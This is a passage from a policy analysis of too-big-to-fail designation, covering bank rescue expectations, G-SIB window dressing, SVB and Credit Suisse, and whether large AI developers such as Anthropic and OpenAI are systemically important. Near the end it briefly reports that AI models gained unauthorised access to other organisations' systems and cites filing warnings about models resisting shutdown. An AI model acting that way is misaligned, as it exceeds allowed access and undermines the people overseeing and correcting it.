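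Studies of the savings banks have produced results that are difficult to reconcile. Körner and Schnabel (2013), in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, concluded that these banks took more risk after 2001 because the Landesbanken passed on their higher funding costs, which reduced the savings banks' future profits. Gropp and colleagues had found that savings banks tied to the most heavily downgraded Landesbanken had safer customers.

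The case is still relevant to designation because the post-2008 reforms also tried to withdraw a guarantee, though an implicit one. The Landesbanken show what can go wrong when a government announces the end of its support years before the change affects lenders. The savings banks, with average assets of €1.8 billion, are a weaker guide to giant banks. Gropp and colleagues chose them partly because they were small, since investors might expect the state to rescue a giant bank whatever the law said.

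### Do lenders still expect a rescue?

Bond prices can reveal what lenders expect, but only with the help of a model. In simplified form:

expected yearly loss = chance that the bank fails × chance of no rescue × share of the loan lost without a rescue

Suppose a bank has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and its lenders would lose half their money if it failed without a rescue. If they think the chance of no rescue is 5 percent, they expect to lose 0.025 percent of their money a year. If they raise that estimate to 13 percent, they expect to lose 0.065 percent, or 2.6 times as much. So lenders can more than double what they charge a bank for this risk while still believing that the state would probably save it.

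Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, studied six American G-SIBs, including JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup. They used accounts and the prices of shares, share options and debt to estimate how close each bank was to insolvency, then calculated what chance of a rescue would explain the interest that lenders demanded. According to *Still too big to fail?* (2025), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, the implied chance of no rescue was about 5 percent before the 2008 financial crisis. It jumped to about 10 percent after the crisis and later reached as much as 20 percent. Adjusted for the risk of insolvency, the banks' borrowing costs rose by roughly 170 percent.

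The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, cites the paper as evidence that the reforms have greatly weakened implicit guarantees. They probably have, but the average estimate of the chance of a rescue is still about 87 percent, and a lender that confident of being rescued is still relying on the state.

*The End of Market Discipline?* (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2022) used American corporate bonds from 1990 to 2020 to measure how much more firms paid to borrow when they became riskier. Until 2011, the increase was smaller for the largest tenth of financial firms than for smaller financial firms or for large companies in other industries. From 2012 the study found no significant difference, even in the market panic of March 2020. This result is more optimistic than that of Berndt and colleagues, but both can be true. Acharya and colleagues compare big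 firms with small ones, so their method would not detect a belief that both would be rescued.

Falasconi (2025), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, tries to separate the effects of bailout expectations from those of regulation. The gap between the rate large American banks paid on unsecured borrowing and a safe interest rate was 0.34 percentage points wider after 2010 than before 2008. In Falasconi's model, lower bailout expectations added 0.28 points and worse underlying business conditions added 0.18, while higher capital requirements subtracted 0.12 by making failure less likely. Banks also demanded more compensation for holding risky assets, and lower bailout expectations and tighter regulation contributed about equally to that increase.

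Another of his estimates is less reassuring. Lenders' expected loss if a bank failed rose from about 10 percent before the crisis to close to 30 percent for much of the 2010s, but fell to about 20 percent by 2020. Lenders may slowly have been regaining confidence that they would be protected if a bank failed.

None of these models measures lenders' belief in rescue directly, which is a weakness. Berndt and colleagues, for instance, attribute whatever their estimate of insolvency risk leaves unexplained to this belief, so any error in that estimate also affects their estimate of the rescue probability. Even if lenders did come to see rescue as less likely, designation may not be the reason, because they had also seen Lehman fail and the Dodd-Frank Act had given the authorities new powers to impose losses on creditors.

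### What the label gave and the rules took away

*The perennial challenge to counter Too-Big-to-Fail in banking* (Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt, 2015) comes closest to separating the effect of the G-SIB label from the effect of its rules. It tracks the share prices of the world's 300 largest banks, from 52 countries, around 12 announcements between 2008 and 2011, some about future rules and others revealing which banks the rules would cover. News about the rules reduced the value of the affected banks, but news that a bank was on the list raised it, which offset part of the loss.

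The researchers attribute that gain to investors becoming more confident of a rescue, and the pattern across banks supports this explanation. The Swiss Finance Institute's *Is the New Regulation for Global Systemically Important Banks Effective* (2015) explains that shares in partly state-owned banks rose less on the news, presumably because investors already expected the state to save them. Banks facing a higher surcharge also gained less. Moenninghoff and colleagues conclude that regulators removed a useful doubt about which banks had government backing by publishing the names.

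Share prices only partly show how designation affected banks. All 12 announcements came during or soon after a global crisis, when bank shares moved for many reasons. A fall in share price is also hard to interpret, because shareholders lose whether a rule burdens the bank needlessly or removes a subsidy it should never have had.

Investors could also see designation as a net cost. MetLife's shares rose by about 5 percent on the day in 2016 when a judge cancelled its designation, although the Federal Reserve had not yet imposed a capital requirement on it. Its investors evidently expected the coming rules to hurt the company more than any promise of rescue would help it. An insurer has less to gain from such a promise than a bank because it depends much less on lenders who can withdraw their money overnight.

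The surcharge was also meant to make banks less systemically important. Goel, Lewrick and Mathur (2021), in *Does regulation only bite the less profitable?*, found that less profitable G-SIBs reduced their systemic importance compared with similar banks outside the regime, while more profitable ones kept growing in step with their peers. Highly profitable banks can raise the extra capital more easily and would lose more profit by shrinking, so they have less reason to shrink. G-SIBs do not seem to have cut lending more than other banks did. *Playing it safe*, an analysis by the Bank for International Settlements, found that lending followed a similar path in both groups.

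### Smaller at the end of December

Regulators calculated most G-SIB scores from figures for the last day of the year. A bank could therefore lower its surcharge by shrinking briefly in December, a practice known as window dressing.

*Behind the scenes of the beauty contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2019) tests whether banks lower their systemic importance scores at the end of the year, using quarterly data on 97 euro-area banks from 2014 to 2017. Eight were global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), another 14 were large enough that they had to report their scores, and the other 75 served as a comparison. In the last quarter of the year, the average G-SIB's score fell by 11.6 points more than in other quarters, while the comparison banks' scores fell by only 0.3 points.

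Norwick, the hypothetical bank, could lower its score from 231 to about 219 in this way. That would put it in the lowest bucket and cut its required capital by €4 billion, even though it would return to its previous size in January.

Other charges on European banks, including some national bank taxes, also depend on year-end figures and could produce the same December dip. So Behn and colleagues checked whether banks with more to gain from a lower G-SIB score shrank more, and found that they did. Scores fell by about 8 points more at banks whose previous score was close to a threshold between buckets. The fall was also larger at banks that did a lot of business in repos, very short loans secured by bonds or other assets. A bank can let these loans expire before the reporting date.

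This behaviour harms others. Businesses that rely on repos find them scarcer when many banks withdraw at once, and the European Central Bank (2023) documents sharp year-end drops in repo volumes at 22 large banks. Naylor and colleagues (2024) point out that because scores are relative, a few banks that shrink at the right moment can change the capital requirements of all the rest.

American banks dispute that they do the same. *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing*, a paper from the Financial Services Forum, examined American data from 2018 to 2023 and found no clear case of systematic window dressing. The Forum represents the banks that pay the surcharge, but a difference between the continents is plausible, since American regulators already used averages over a period for some other requirements. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed basing G-SIB scores on averages too, which would give banks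 much less reason to cut back briefly in December.

### How GE Capital got off the list

GE Capital shrank permanently after FSOC designated it in 2013. At the time, it was one of the largest lenders in the United States, with more than $500 billion of assets, and it relied heavily on short-term borrowing. In April 2015 General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business and seek to have the designation lifted. By the time FSOC lifted it in June 2016, GE Capital had shed more than half of its assets and sharply cut its short-term borrowing, and it no longer owned an American bank.

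Acharya and colleagues mention it as a firm that shrank to avoid the new rules. Supporters of designation can fairly claim this as a success, because the company got off the list by removing particular dangers that FSOC had identified.

But General Electric had other reasons to sell. Its finance arm had nearly brought down the group in 2008, when it needed government guarantees to keep borrowing, and had been shrinking since. Many shareholders wanted an industrial company without a large lender attached. Designation probably made the sale faster and more complete, but one case cannot show by how much.

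Some of GE Capital's business also went to banks designated as G-SIBs. Wells Fargo bought a large part of its commercial lending, and Goldman Sachs took over about $16 billion of its deposits. The sales therefore reduced the danger from GE Capital partly by making these banks larger, though the banks were more closely supervised and had more stable funding.

MetLife tried to escape designation both by suing and by restructuring. In January 2016, while its lawsuit was still before the court, it announced that it would separate from much of its American retail business, citing the burden of designation as one reason.

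### The official evaluation

The Financial Stability Board published its own evaluation of the reforms in April 2021. It found that large banks had more capital and had become easier to wind up, and that market prices suggested lenders saw a greater risk of losing money. It found no serious harm to the supply of credit and concluded that the benefits to society exceeded the costs. It also found that some authorities still lacked the information or powers to wind up a large bank, and that governments had continued to put public money into some failing ones.

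The FSB had helped design the programme it was assessing, but it used academic advisers and a public consultation, and its findings broadly match the independent research. It could not examine the failure of a G-SIB, because none had failed since the first list in 2011.

### March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank was not a G-SIB. It had about $209 billion of assets, and Congress had decided in 2018 that banks below $250 billion would no longer automatically face the strictest American rules. The bank mostly served technology companies and their investors, and it had put much of their money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. More than 90 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion. By the time regulators closed the bank the next morning, customers had asked for another $100 billion.

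Two days later the government promised to protect every depositor in full, but not shareholders or bondholders. It used an exception in a 1991 law that Congress had passed to limit such rescues. The exception applies if a failure would seriously threaten financial stability. It requires approval from two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board, and the Treasury Secretary, who must consult the president. Brewer and Jagtiani had warned in 2011 that this procedure might have made rescues more formal without ending them. The FDIC later recovered the cost of covering the uninsured deposits through a special charge that fell mainly on the largest banks.

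The bank was rescued even though it had not been designated. Officials concluded that it was systemically important over a weekend, when they feared that depositors would run from similar banks on Monday. Staying off the list gave such a bank lighter rules beforehand, and its depositors still received much the same protection afterwards.

Credit Suisse was designated systemically important and had a capital surcharge and a resolution plan. At the end of 2022, its equity was about 14 percent of its risk-weighted assets, comfortably above the requirement. But capital absorbs losses and doesn't prevent withdrawals. After years of scandals and losses, clients no longer trusted the bank, and they withdrew money faster than it could cope with.

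The plan for Credit Suisse was to write off its loss-absorbing bonds or convert them into shares, which would recapitalise the bank under new owners. On 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities instead arranged for UBS, the country's other G-SIB, to buy it for CHF 3 billion. The central bank offered up to CHF 200 billion of additional loans, half of them with a government guarantee, and the government promised to cover up to CHF 9 billion of UBS's losses. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterwards that following the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis.

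The rescue only partly protected investors. Credit Suisse's shareholders lost more than half of what their shares had been worth two days earlier, and the regulator wiped out about CHF 16 billion of the bank's riskiest bonds. But holders of more than CHF 50 billion of other loss-absorbing bonds lost nothing. UBS gave up the government's guarantees that August, so taxpayers did not have to pay for them.

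The FSB reviewed the episode in October 2023 and stood by the international framework. It found that the Swiss authorities could have carried out the plan, and that the preparations had at least given them a second option. It also found unsolved problems, including the legal difficulty of converting bonds held by American investors. These conclusions may be right, but a lender to a large bank will care most about what the government does when the bank is failing. In this case, the Swiss government chose a merger with public support over a plan it had spent years preparing.

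Both countries also ended up with larger banks. UBS absorbed its only domestic rival of similar size and moved up a bucket on the next G-SIB list. In the United States, JPMorgan Chase, already the highest-scoring bank in the world, bought most of First Republic when it failed in May 2023. The main estimates of rescue expectations do not yet cover these events. Berndt told the Australian National University that the study's data end in 2022, so its finding that belief in rescues has declined may be out of date.

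### What the evidence can and cannot separate

The finding with the broadest support is that an expected rescue has a market value and banks act on it. Share prices in 1984, merger premiums in the 1990s and bond prices before 2010 all support this. It is also fairly clear that lenders respond when they think they might lose money, and that firms respond to a threshold once they know where it is.

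It is still unknown whether the label itself makes a firm riskier. The studies of share prices show that investors valued the label, but they do not show that managers then took more risk. The German studies do measure risk, but they concern explicit guarantees that carried no label. Since 2011 every G-SIB has faced extra requirements along with its designation, so no one has observed a large bank with the label but without the rules. The American insurers came closest to that situation, but two of the three spent the period trying to shrink or fighting the designation in court.

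There is also no good comparison group. The banks on the list are the largest and most complex in the world, but investors may expect some state support for the banks just below it too. Silicon Valley Bank was not on the list, and the US government still protected all its depositors when it failed in 2023. If investors expect the state to save both groups, researchers who compare them will find little difference and may wrongly conclude that the implicit guarantee has gone.

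## How far are AI developers like systemically important banks?

Like systemically important banks, the largest AI developers have close financial ties to other big companies. But they would probably run out of money much more slowly than banks, because they have no depositors and most of their bills fall due over many years. Their services could still stop overnight, and a faulty model could harm thousands of firms while its developer stayed profitable.

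FSOC cannot designate an AI developer, because its power covers only companies that do mainly financial business. The six factors it uses to assess those companies are still a useful checklist for AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI are the best companies to test it on, because selling AI is almost their entire business. Google and Meta also train advanced models, but they could cover losses on AI with advertising profits.

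### Size

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it had to publish its accounts. OpenAI has put off its listing until the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from the press. The Anthropic figures below come from its filings, as reported in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* and UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. The OpenAI figures come from Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) and, for 2025, from Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

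| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | About $1 trillion at the top of its offer range | $1.25 trillion |
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Latest revenue, as a yearly rate | $68 billion (third quarter of 2026) | $50 billion (November 2026) |
| Spending commitments, mostly for computing | $901 billion, running to 2045 | About $750 billion by the end of the decade |
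| Money available at the end of September | $147 billion, including bank credit lines | More than $130 billion |

Both companies are far above the $50 billion of assets that FSOC used as its first filter in 2012. But a bank's assets are mostly loans and securities funded with other people's money, while a developer's valuation reflects the profits shareholders expect. If those expectations collapsed, the loss to shareholders would not be systemic in itself. Anthropic is also a small employer. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts its revenue over the past year at $6.6 million per employee, which implies a staff of about 5,300.

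Spending that depends on AI is much larger than the developers themselves. Greg Jensen of the investment firm Bridgewater expected Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to invest $650 billion in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025. In *Understanding AI's More Dangerous Phase*, he estimated that technology investment was adding about one percentage point to American economic growth. Much of the four companies' investment serves their own products, so the failure of one developer would put only part of it at risk.

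### Interconnectedness

Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic has promised Google about $114.5 billion for computing power, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. It has also agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If Anthropic failed, SpaceXAI, whose Grok competes with Anthropic's Claude, would lose about $3.1 billion of income a month.

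Some cloud providers also invest in the AI developers that pay them. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and may add $20 billion, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. Both companies own part of Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners".

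OpenAI has similar ties to other companies. Close to half of its $34 billion in costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Oracle and Nvidia rely on it as a major customer.

Because of these links, one disappointment could hurt the same company several times. If AI turns out less profitable than expected, a supplier's shares in a developer lose value and the supplier never receives the revenue the developer promised, but it still has to repay what it borrowed to build data centres. The International Monetary Fund calls this a "triple whammy", according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

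### Substitutability

Customers have more alternatives to a leading AI developer than they would have to a dominant payment system. Semafor's *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout* reports that David Sacks, the Trump administration's lead adviser on AI, pointed to at least five major American developers when he ruled out a rescue in November 2025. Customers can also turn to open models, which anyone can download and run. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that these are only about four months behind the best closed models.

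Some customers switch quickly. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled 13 percent of text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August, according to Yeni Safak. But Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, which suggests that customers moved cheap, high-volume work to open models and kept paying for Claude where quality mattered more. Vercel's users are programmers, who probably find switching easier than a hospital or a bank would.

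Rivals might also lack the spare capacity to replace a large developer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic told investors demand for its models has consistently exceeded the computing power available. If a large developer suddenly stopped serving customers, its rivals might have good enough models but too few chips to serve everybody. The owners of the idle chips could eventually rent them to someone else, but customers might wait weeks or months.

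### Leverage

Anthropic has little leverage by the usual measure. Its accounts show a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that comes from a rise in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that investors can swap for shares, so their value rose with Anthropic's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz already treats them as shares. His *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in hand.

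Anthropic's spending commitments look more like debt. At its latest pace, the company would need 13 years of revenue to cover them. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) examined $630 billion of its contracts and found that it cannot cancel about 70 percent of them by value. Unlike a borrower repaying a loan, though, Anthropic will be paying for computing power that it can use to earn money.

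Anthropic's suppliers carry much of the financial risk. Anthropic spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026, because cloud companies had bought the chips and built the data centres. Its balance sheet does not include any money those companies borrowed to do this.

### Liquidity and maturity mismatch

A bank must repay its debts at short notice, while the loans it owns are repaid slowly. Anthropic has the opposite mismatch, since it must pay its suppliers for years while most of its customers can leave with little or no notice. Usage-based fees bring in about 80 percent of its revenue, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. As of June, customers had contracted to buy only about $10.8 billion of future services. Anthropic warns that slower growth could strain its finances and make it more likely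 to default on financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

That could happen slowly, as a rough calculation shows. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion of its commitments in the year to September 2027. About half of the total falls due by the end of 2030, so payments after that first year will average roughly $117 billion a year until then. With the $81 billion from its share sale, Anthropic's reserves come to about $225 billion. If all its revenue went on computing, those reserves would last beyond 2030 if revenue stopped growing, or until around the beginning of 2030 if revenue halved. Salaries and other costs, which this leaves out, mean the reserves wouldn't last as long, but Anthropic would still have years to renegotiate, cut spending or find a buyer.

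OpenAI has less financial room. If it spread $750 billion evenly over four years, it would owe almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its current revenue. Payments will probably start lower and rise, and OpenAI may be able to cancel some of them, but it still needs either very fast growth or new investors. But its revenue barely grew in October and November, and it cut a planned fundraising round from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped, EconoTimes reports. Investors refusing to put in more money is the closest a developer comes to a bank run, but unlike depositors, they cannot withdraw what they have already invested in shares.

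### Existing supervision

Anthropic must now publish accounts and disclose risks to investors, which is much more than OpenAI has to do. The writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the *Financial Times* then verified them.

Disclosure to investors is very different from bank supervision. The Federal Reserve can examine a bank's books, test whether it would survive a recession and order it to hold more capital. No authority does this for AI developers or adds up what they collectively owe to the same suppliers and lenders, so on this factor they look much like AIG before 2008.

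### Would one developer's insolvency spread?

On 25 September 2026, Jeff Schmid, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, said the Federal Reserve needs to find out whether "we [are] moving to a too-big-to-fail AI ecosystem", CNA reported. He did not claim that this had already happened. He was asking about a network of firms and contracts, which is harder to designate than a single company.

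Daleep Singh, an economist at the investment manager PGIM and a former US deputy national security adviser, described how trouble at OpenAI might spread in Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* (December 2025). Microsoft and Meta buy chips partly because they fear being left behind, so they would buy fewer if OpenAI got into trouble. Perhaps half of the AI investment that was lifting American growth at the time would stop. Chips also serve as collateral for billions of dollars of loans, so falling demand would reduce the value of both the chips and the loans.

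One of Anthropic's contracts shows how such a loss would reach lenders. In October 2026, Bank of America, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a $63 billion deal in which a new company buys chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic. According to UA.News, if Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount, Broadcom will make up the difference.

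If Anthropic defaulted with $60 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay the lenders $23.5 billion to bring their recovery up to the $43.5 billion it has guaranteed. The lenders would lose the remaining $16.5 billion. If the equipment sold for $43.5 billion or more, Broadcom would pay nothing. The guarantee protects the lenders from part of the loss, but Broadcom would have to pay just when its chips had become hard to sell. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, warned that such guarantees may make individual lenders safer while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

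The deal is larger than the roughly $50 billion that banks had at stake in AIG in 2008. But AIG's trading partners faced possible losses within days, during a panic, and many of them relied on funding they could lose overnight. A loss on leased chips would emerge over months, and the lenders would own the chips.

The economist Gary Smith, quoted in Mind Matters, argues that OpenAI's failure would not set off a crisis like that of 2008, when financial firms were highly leveraged. Commercial banks then had assets of more than 10 times their equity, AIG about 20 times, and investment banks 30 to 40 times. If a bank's assets are 10 times its equity, a 10 percent fall in their value wipes out that equity. At 40 times, a 2.5 percent fall is enough. Most large technology companies have little or no leverage, so Smith expects those OpenAI owes money to survive its failure.

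This is convincing for Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, which earn huge profits from other businesses. It is less convincing for companies that borrow to serve a developer. Oracle has taken on heavy debt to build data centres, and Anthropic also rents computing power from much smaller cloud companies, including Nscale and Lambda. Even the richest firms now need more outside money. Meta sold $15 billion of bonds in early November to pay for AI, according to a headline carried with The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026).

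In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, gives a different reason to expect limited damage. He points out that much of the promised investment consists of data centres nobody has built and chips nobody has shipped. Other companies could use the existing data centres and hire the staff. A bankrupt car maker's factories, by contrast, would be expensive to convert.

Leicht is probably right about the physical assets, but lenders can lose money on a data centre that stays busy. If a new tenant pays half the old rent, the owner may default even though the building is still in use. Some chips are also harder to reuse than others. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told *Fortune* that Google's specialised chips, which Broadcom produces, would be riskier to lease again than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. Anthropic's $63 billion lease covers chips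 of this kind.

Leicht also concedes that it is hard to see how the rest of the industry could survive if OpenAI failed, because OpenAI's deals would collapse and investors would lose faith in AI generally. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in November 2025 that if his company failed, others would keep serving customers and the economy would be fine. His view has become easier to defend since then, because Anthropic now earns more than OpenAI and investors no longer have to judge the whole industry by OpenAI.

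An insolvent developer could therefore badly hurt some suppliers, lenders and shareholders, and a general loss of confidence could slow the American economy. The losses could cause a financial crisis only if they fell on institutions that are heavily indebted and rely on short-term funding. To answer his question, Schmid would need to know how much banks, insurers and private credit funds have lent against developers' promises, and nobody has published a full account of that.

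### What happens when a service stops

Businesses have quickly come to depend on AI developers. Hindustan Times reports that the number of organisations paying Anthropic $100,000 or more a year rose from under 1,000 to almost 12,000 in twelve months. OpenAI also earns most of its revenue from businesses. No single customer provides more than 10 percent of Anthropic's revenue, but the top five provide about a quarter. Some big buyers build Claude into their own products, so a company may rely on it without a contract with Anthropic.

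British regulators have some of the best information about AI use in finance. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) cites a November 2024 survey in which about three-quarters of UK financial firms already used AI. Large general-purpose models accounted for roughly a sixth of the uses. The survey is old for this market, and a firm that uses AI may still be able to operate without it.

Shelby, a researcher at Oxford, sorts AI services by what a firm could do if it lost them. A service is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model with acceptable effort, degradable if it could fall back on staff or simpler software and provide a worse service, and irreducible if it has no workable fallback. A bank can manage without its customer-service chatbot while it still has a staffed call centre. But a bank that shut down its old system for spotting suspicious payments after replacing it with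 an AI model may have no fallback.

A service can move from one group to another without anyone deciding it. If a bank's chatbot works well, the bank may cut its call-centre staff, and after a few years the remaining staff could not handle the calls without it. Shelby does not count a fallback that exists only on paper. Dependence is therefore hard to measure from outside, because two firms with identical contracts and written emergency plans may depend on a developer to very different degrees.

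Outages so far have been disruptive but short. On 10 June 2025, a fault at OpenAI made ChatGPT slow or unavailable for much of the day. On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, a company that routes and protects internet traffic, cut many users off from ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. Neither outage did lasting damage to the economy, but both happened when businesses used AI far less than they do now.

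The Cloudflare failure also shows why paying two developers is an incomplete safeguard, since both may rely on the same supplier. Developers compete for space at the same few cloud companies, and most of the world's capacity to make the most advanced chips is in Taiwan. Anthropic spreads its risk by using chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, but an earthquake in Taiwan or a blockade of the island could affect all four.

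A developer's suppliers can also withdraw. SpaceX disclosed in May 2026 that either side could end an earlier version of its computing contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, according to *meet the father of claude* on inter.capital, an investor's blog. If the enlarged contract has the same clause, SpaceX, a competitor, could remove a large part of Anthropic's computing power within three months, even if Anthropic's finances were healthy.

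### How firms acquire a weakness that none can see

Suppose 100 banks each use an AI model to approve payments, and each model has a 1 percent chance of making a serious mistake in any year. If every bank has its own independent model, about one bank a year will have a problem, and the other 99 can keep payments moving. The chance that 10 or more banks have a problem in the same year is less than one in 10 million.

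If all 100 banks use the same model, the average is still one failure per bank every 100 years, so each bank's own risk assessment is unchanged. But when the model goes wrong, all 100 banks make the same mistake at once. Adding more banks doesn't help, because they would share the fault.

Federal Reserve economists Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee develop this idea mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). They study AI agents, which take actions, such as moving money or changing records, as well as give answers. They prove that when many agents share a model, the average loss in the worst cases has a minimum that does not fall as the number of agents grows. Attackers make the problem worse because a method that defeats one copy of the model may defeat all of them. The possible reward therefore rises with the number of users, while the cost of finding the method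 stays the same.

Individual banks have little reason to reduce their shared dependence on the same model. A bank that pays for a different model bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to other banks, which become less likely to fail at the same time as it does. The bank also may not know which model its competitors use. Shelby argues that only an authority with information from the whole sector can see the shared dependence.

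Using a variety of models would reduce the danger but not remove it. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents built on different models can still act alike if they copy or defer to one another, especially under stress. For example, a trading agent that sells because other agents are selling will add to a panic regardless of who built it.

This work is preliminary and its simulations use illustrative numbers, so regulators cannot use it to estimate how large the danger is today. One of its strongest results, that only prevention works against irreversible harm, also depends on the assumption that a human reviewer cannot stop the harmful action in time. That is reasonable for a payment that settles in a second, but less so for a loan that takes a week to approve.

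### Where the comparison breaks

Banks can fail suddenly because depositors may rush to withdraw their money, and AI developers have no depositors. Bank rules on capital, deposit insurance and emergency lending are all meant to prevent such runs or limit their damage. An AI developer's customers can also leave quickly, but they take away future revenue and have no claim on its cash. They have less reason to race each other, because a customer who stays with a struggling developer usually risks only having to change supplier later, while the last depositor to reach a failing bank may get nothing.

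Capital is also less useful to an AI developer than to a bank. A bank's losses are financial, so a reserve of money can absorb them. Nagaraj and Lee point out that no such reserve exists for many of the harms an AI agent can cause. Money cannot make published medical records private again, or treat patients whom a hospital turned away because criminals used an agent to shut down its computers.

Finally, a developer can cause harm without being in financial trouble. Financial Express reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during sessions of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In September 2025 the company detected Chinese state-sponsored hackers using its coding tool to attack about 30 targets, with a few successes. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times its level a year earlier,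 so a bank examiner would have found few signs of financial distress. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes the filing's warnings about worse outcomes, including models that resist being shut down and people who use them to develop weapons.

The known incidents show that harm can happen this way, though they affected a limited number of organisations rather than a whole economy. But the danger may be growing. According to Shelby, British financial authorities warned in May 2026 that the most advanced models could already outperform skilled human hackers.

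### Which meaning fits today

The strongest evidence that AI developers are systemically important concerns the harm that an interruption to their services would cause. Thousands of organisations already depend on a few developers, and some of these organisations have probably lost the ability to work without them. The developers also share suppliers and have little spare capacity. A long outage would harm customers directly, without first spreading through chip prices and loans. The evidence is stronger for particular services, such as payment monitoring at a bank that has scrapped its old system, than for the economy as a whole, where many users could switch models or tolerate a delay.

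The case based on insolvency is weaker for now, and it applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. It would be much stronger if banks and funds with short-term debts turned out to hold a large share of the loans behind AI data centres. Widespread harm from the models could be the most serious of the three risks, but so far the case for it rests mostly on forecasts and small incidents. A test based on a company's size, debts and connections would also be a poor way to identify the developer most likely to cause such harm.

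## Which laws already single out large AI and technology providers?

Britain and the EU have both designated technology companies that many financial firms rely on, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Neither list includes OpenAI or Anthropic, and no company is on either list for the AI models it develops.

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of AI models that took more than a certain amount of computing to train. These laws are meant to prevent dangerous models, and would do little to keep a service running if its developer went bankrupt. Six companies have also accepted safety commitments in a voluntary accord with the White House.

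| Regime | What it names | Test | Who decides | Main duties | How a provider leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK critical third parties | A company, because of particular services | Whether a failure or disruption could threaten UK financial stability or confidence | The Treasury | Manage risks, test resilience, report incidents | The Treasury removes the designation |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | A company | Effect of a failure, importance of clients, their reliance, substitutability | Three EU financial authorities | Analyse risks, report, accept inspections | It drops off the yearly list |
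| EU AI Act | A model | Advanced capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Automatic, or the European Commission | Test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, prevent theft | The developer persuades the Commission |
| California SB 53 | Nobody by name | A model above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million of revenue | Automatic | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Revenue falls below the line, which removes the extra duties |
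| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nobody by name | Much the same as California's | Automatic | Similar, with faster incident reports | Much the same as in California |
| White House accord | Six companies | None in law | The companies and the White House, by agreement | Form a safety team, hire an outside auditor | It withdraws |

### How Britain designates a supplier

Under British law, the Treasury can designate a supplier to financial firms as a critical third party if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system, or confidence in it. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) lists two factors that officials must consider: how much essential activities depend on the services, and how many and what kinds of financial firms use them. Officials don't have to estimate how likely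 a failure is. Whether such an estimate was required was one of the main issues in MetLife's case against FSOC.

Whether an AI developer qualifies for designation would depend more on what banks use its model for than on how many have bought it. A developer whose model 200 firms used to draft emails would probably not qualify, because those firms could manage without it. A developer might qualify if five of the largest banks could no longer screen payments without its model.

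Before designating a company, the Treasury normally waits for a recommendation from the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (which supervises banks and insurers) and the Financial Conduct Authority (which polices how financial firms treat customers and markets). The Treasury then invites the company to respond, usually within three months, and aims to decide within another three. Parliament does not debate or approve the decision.

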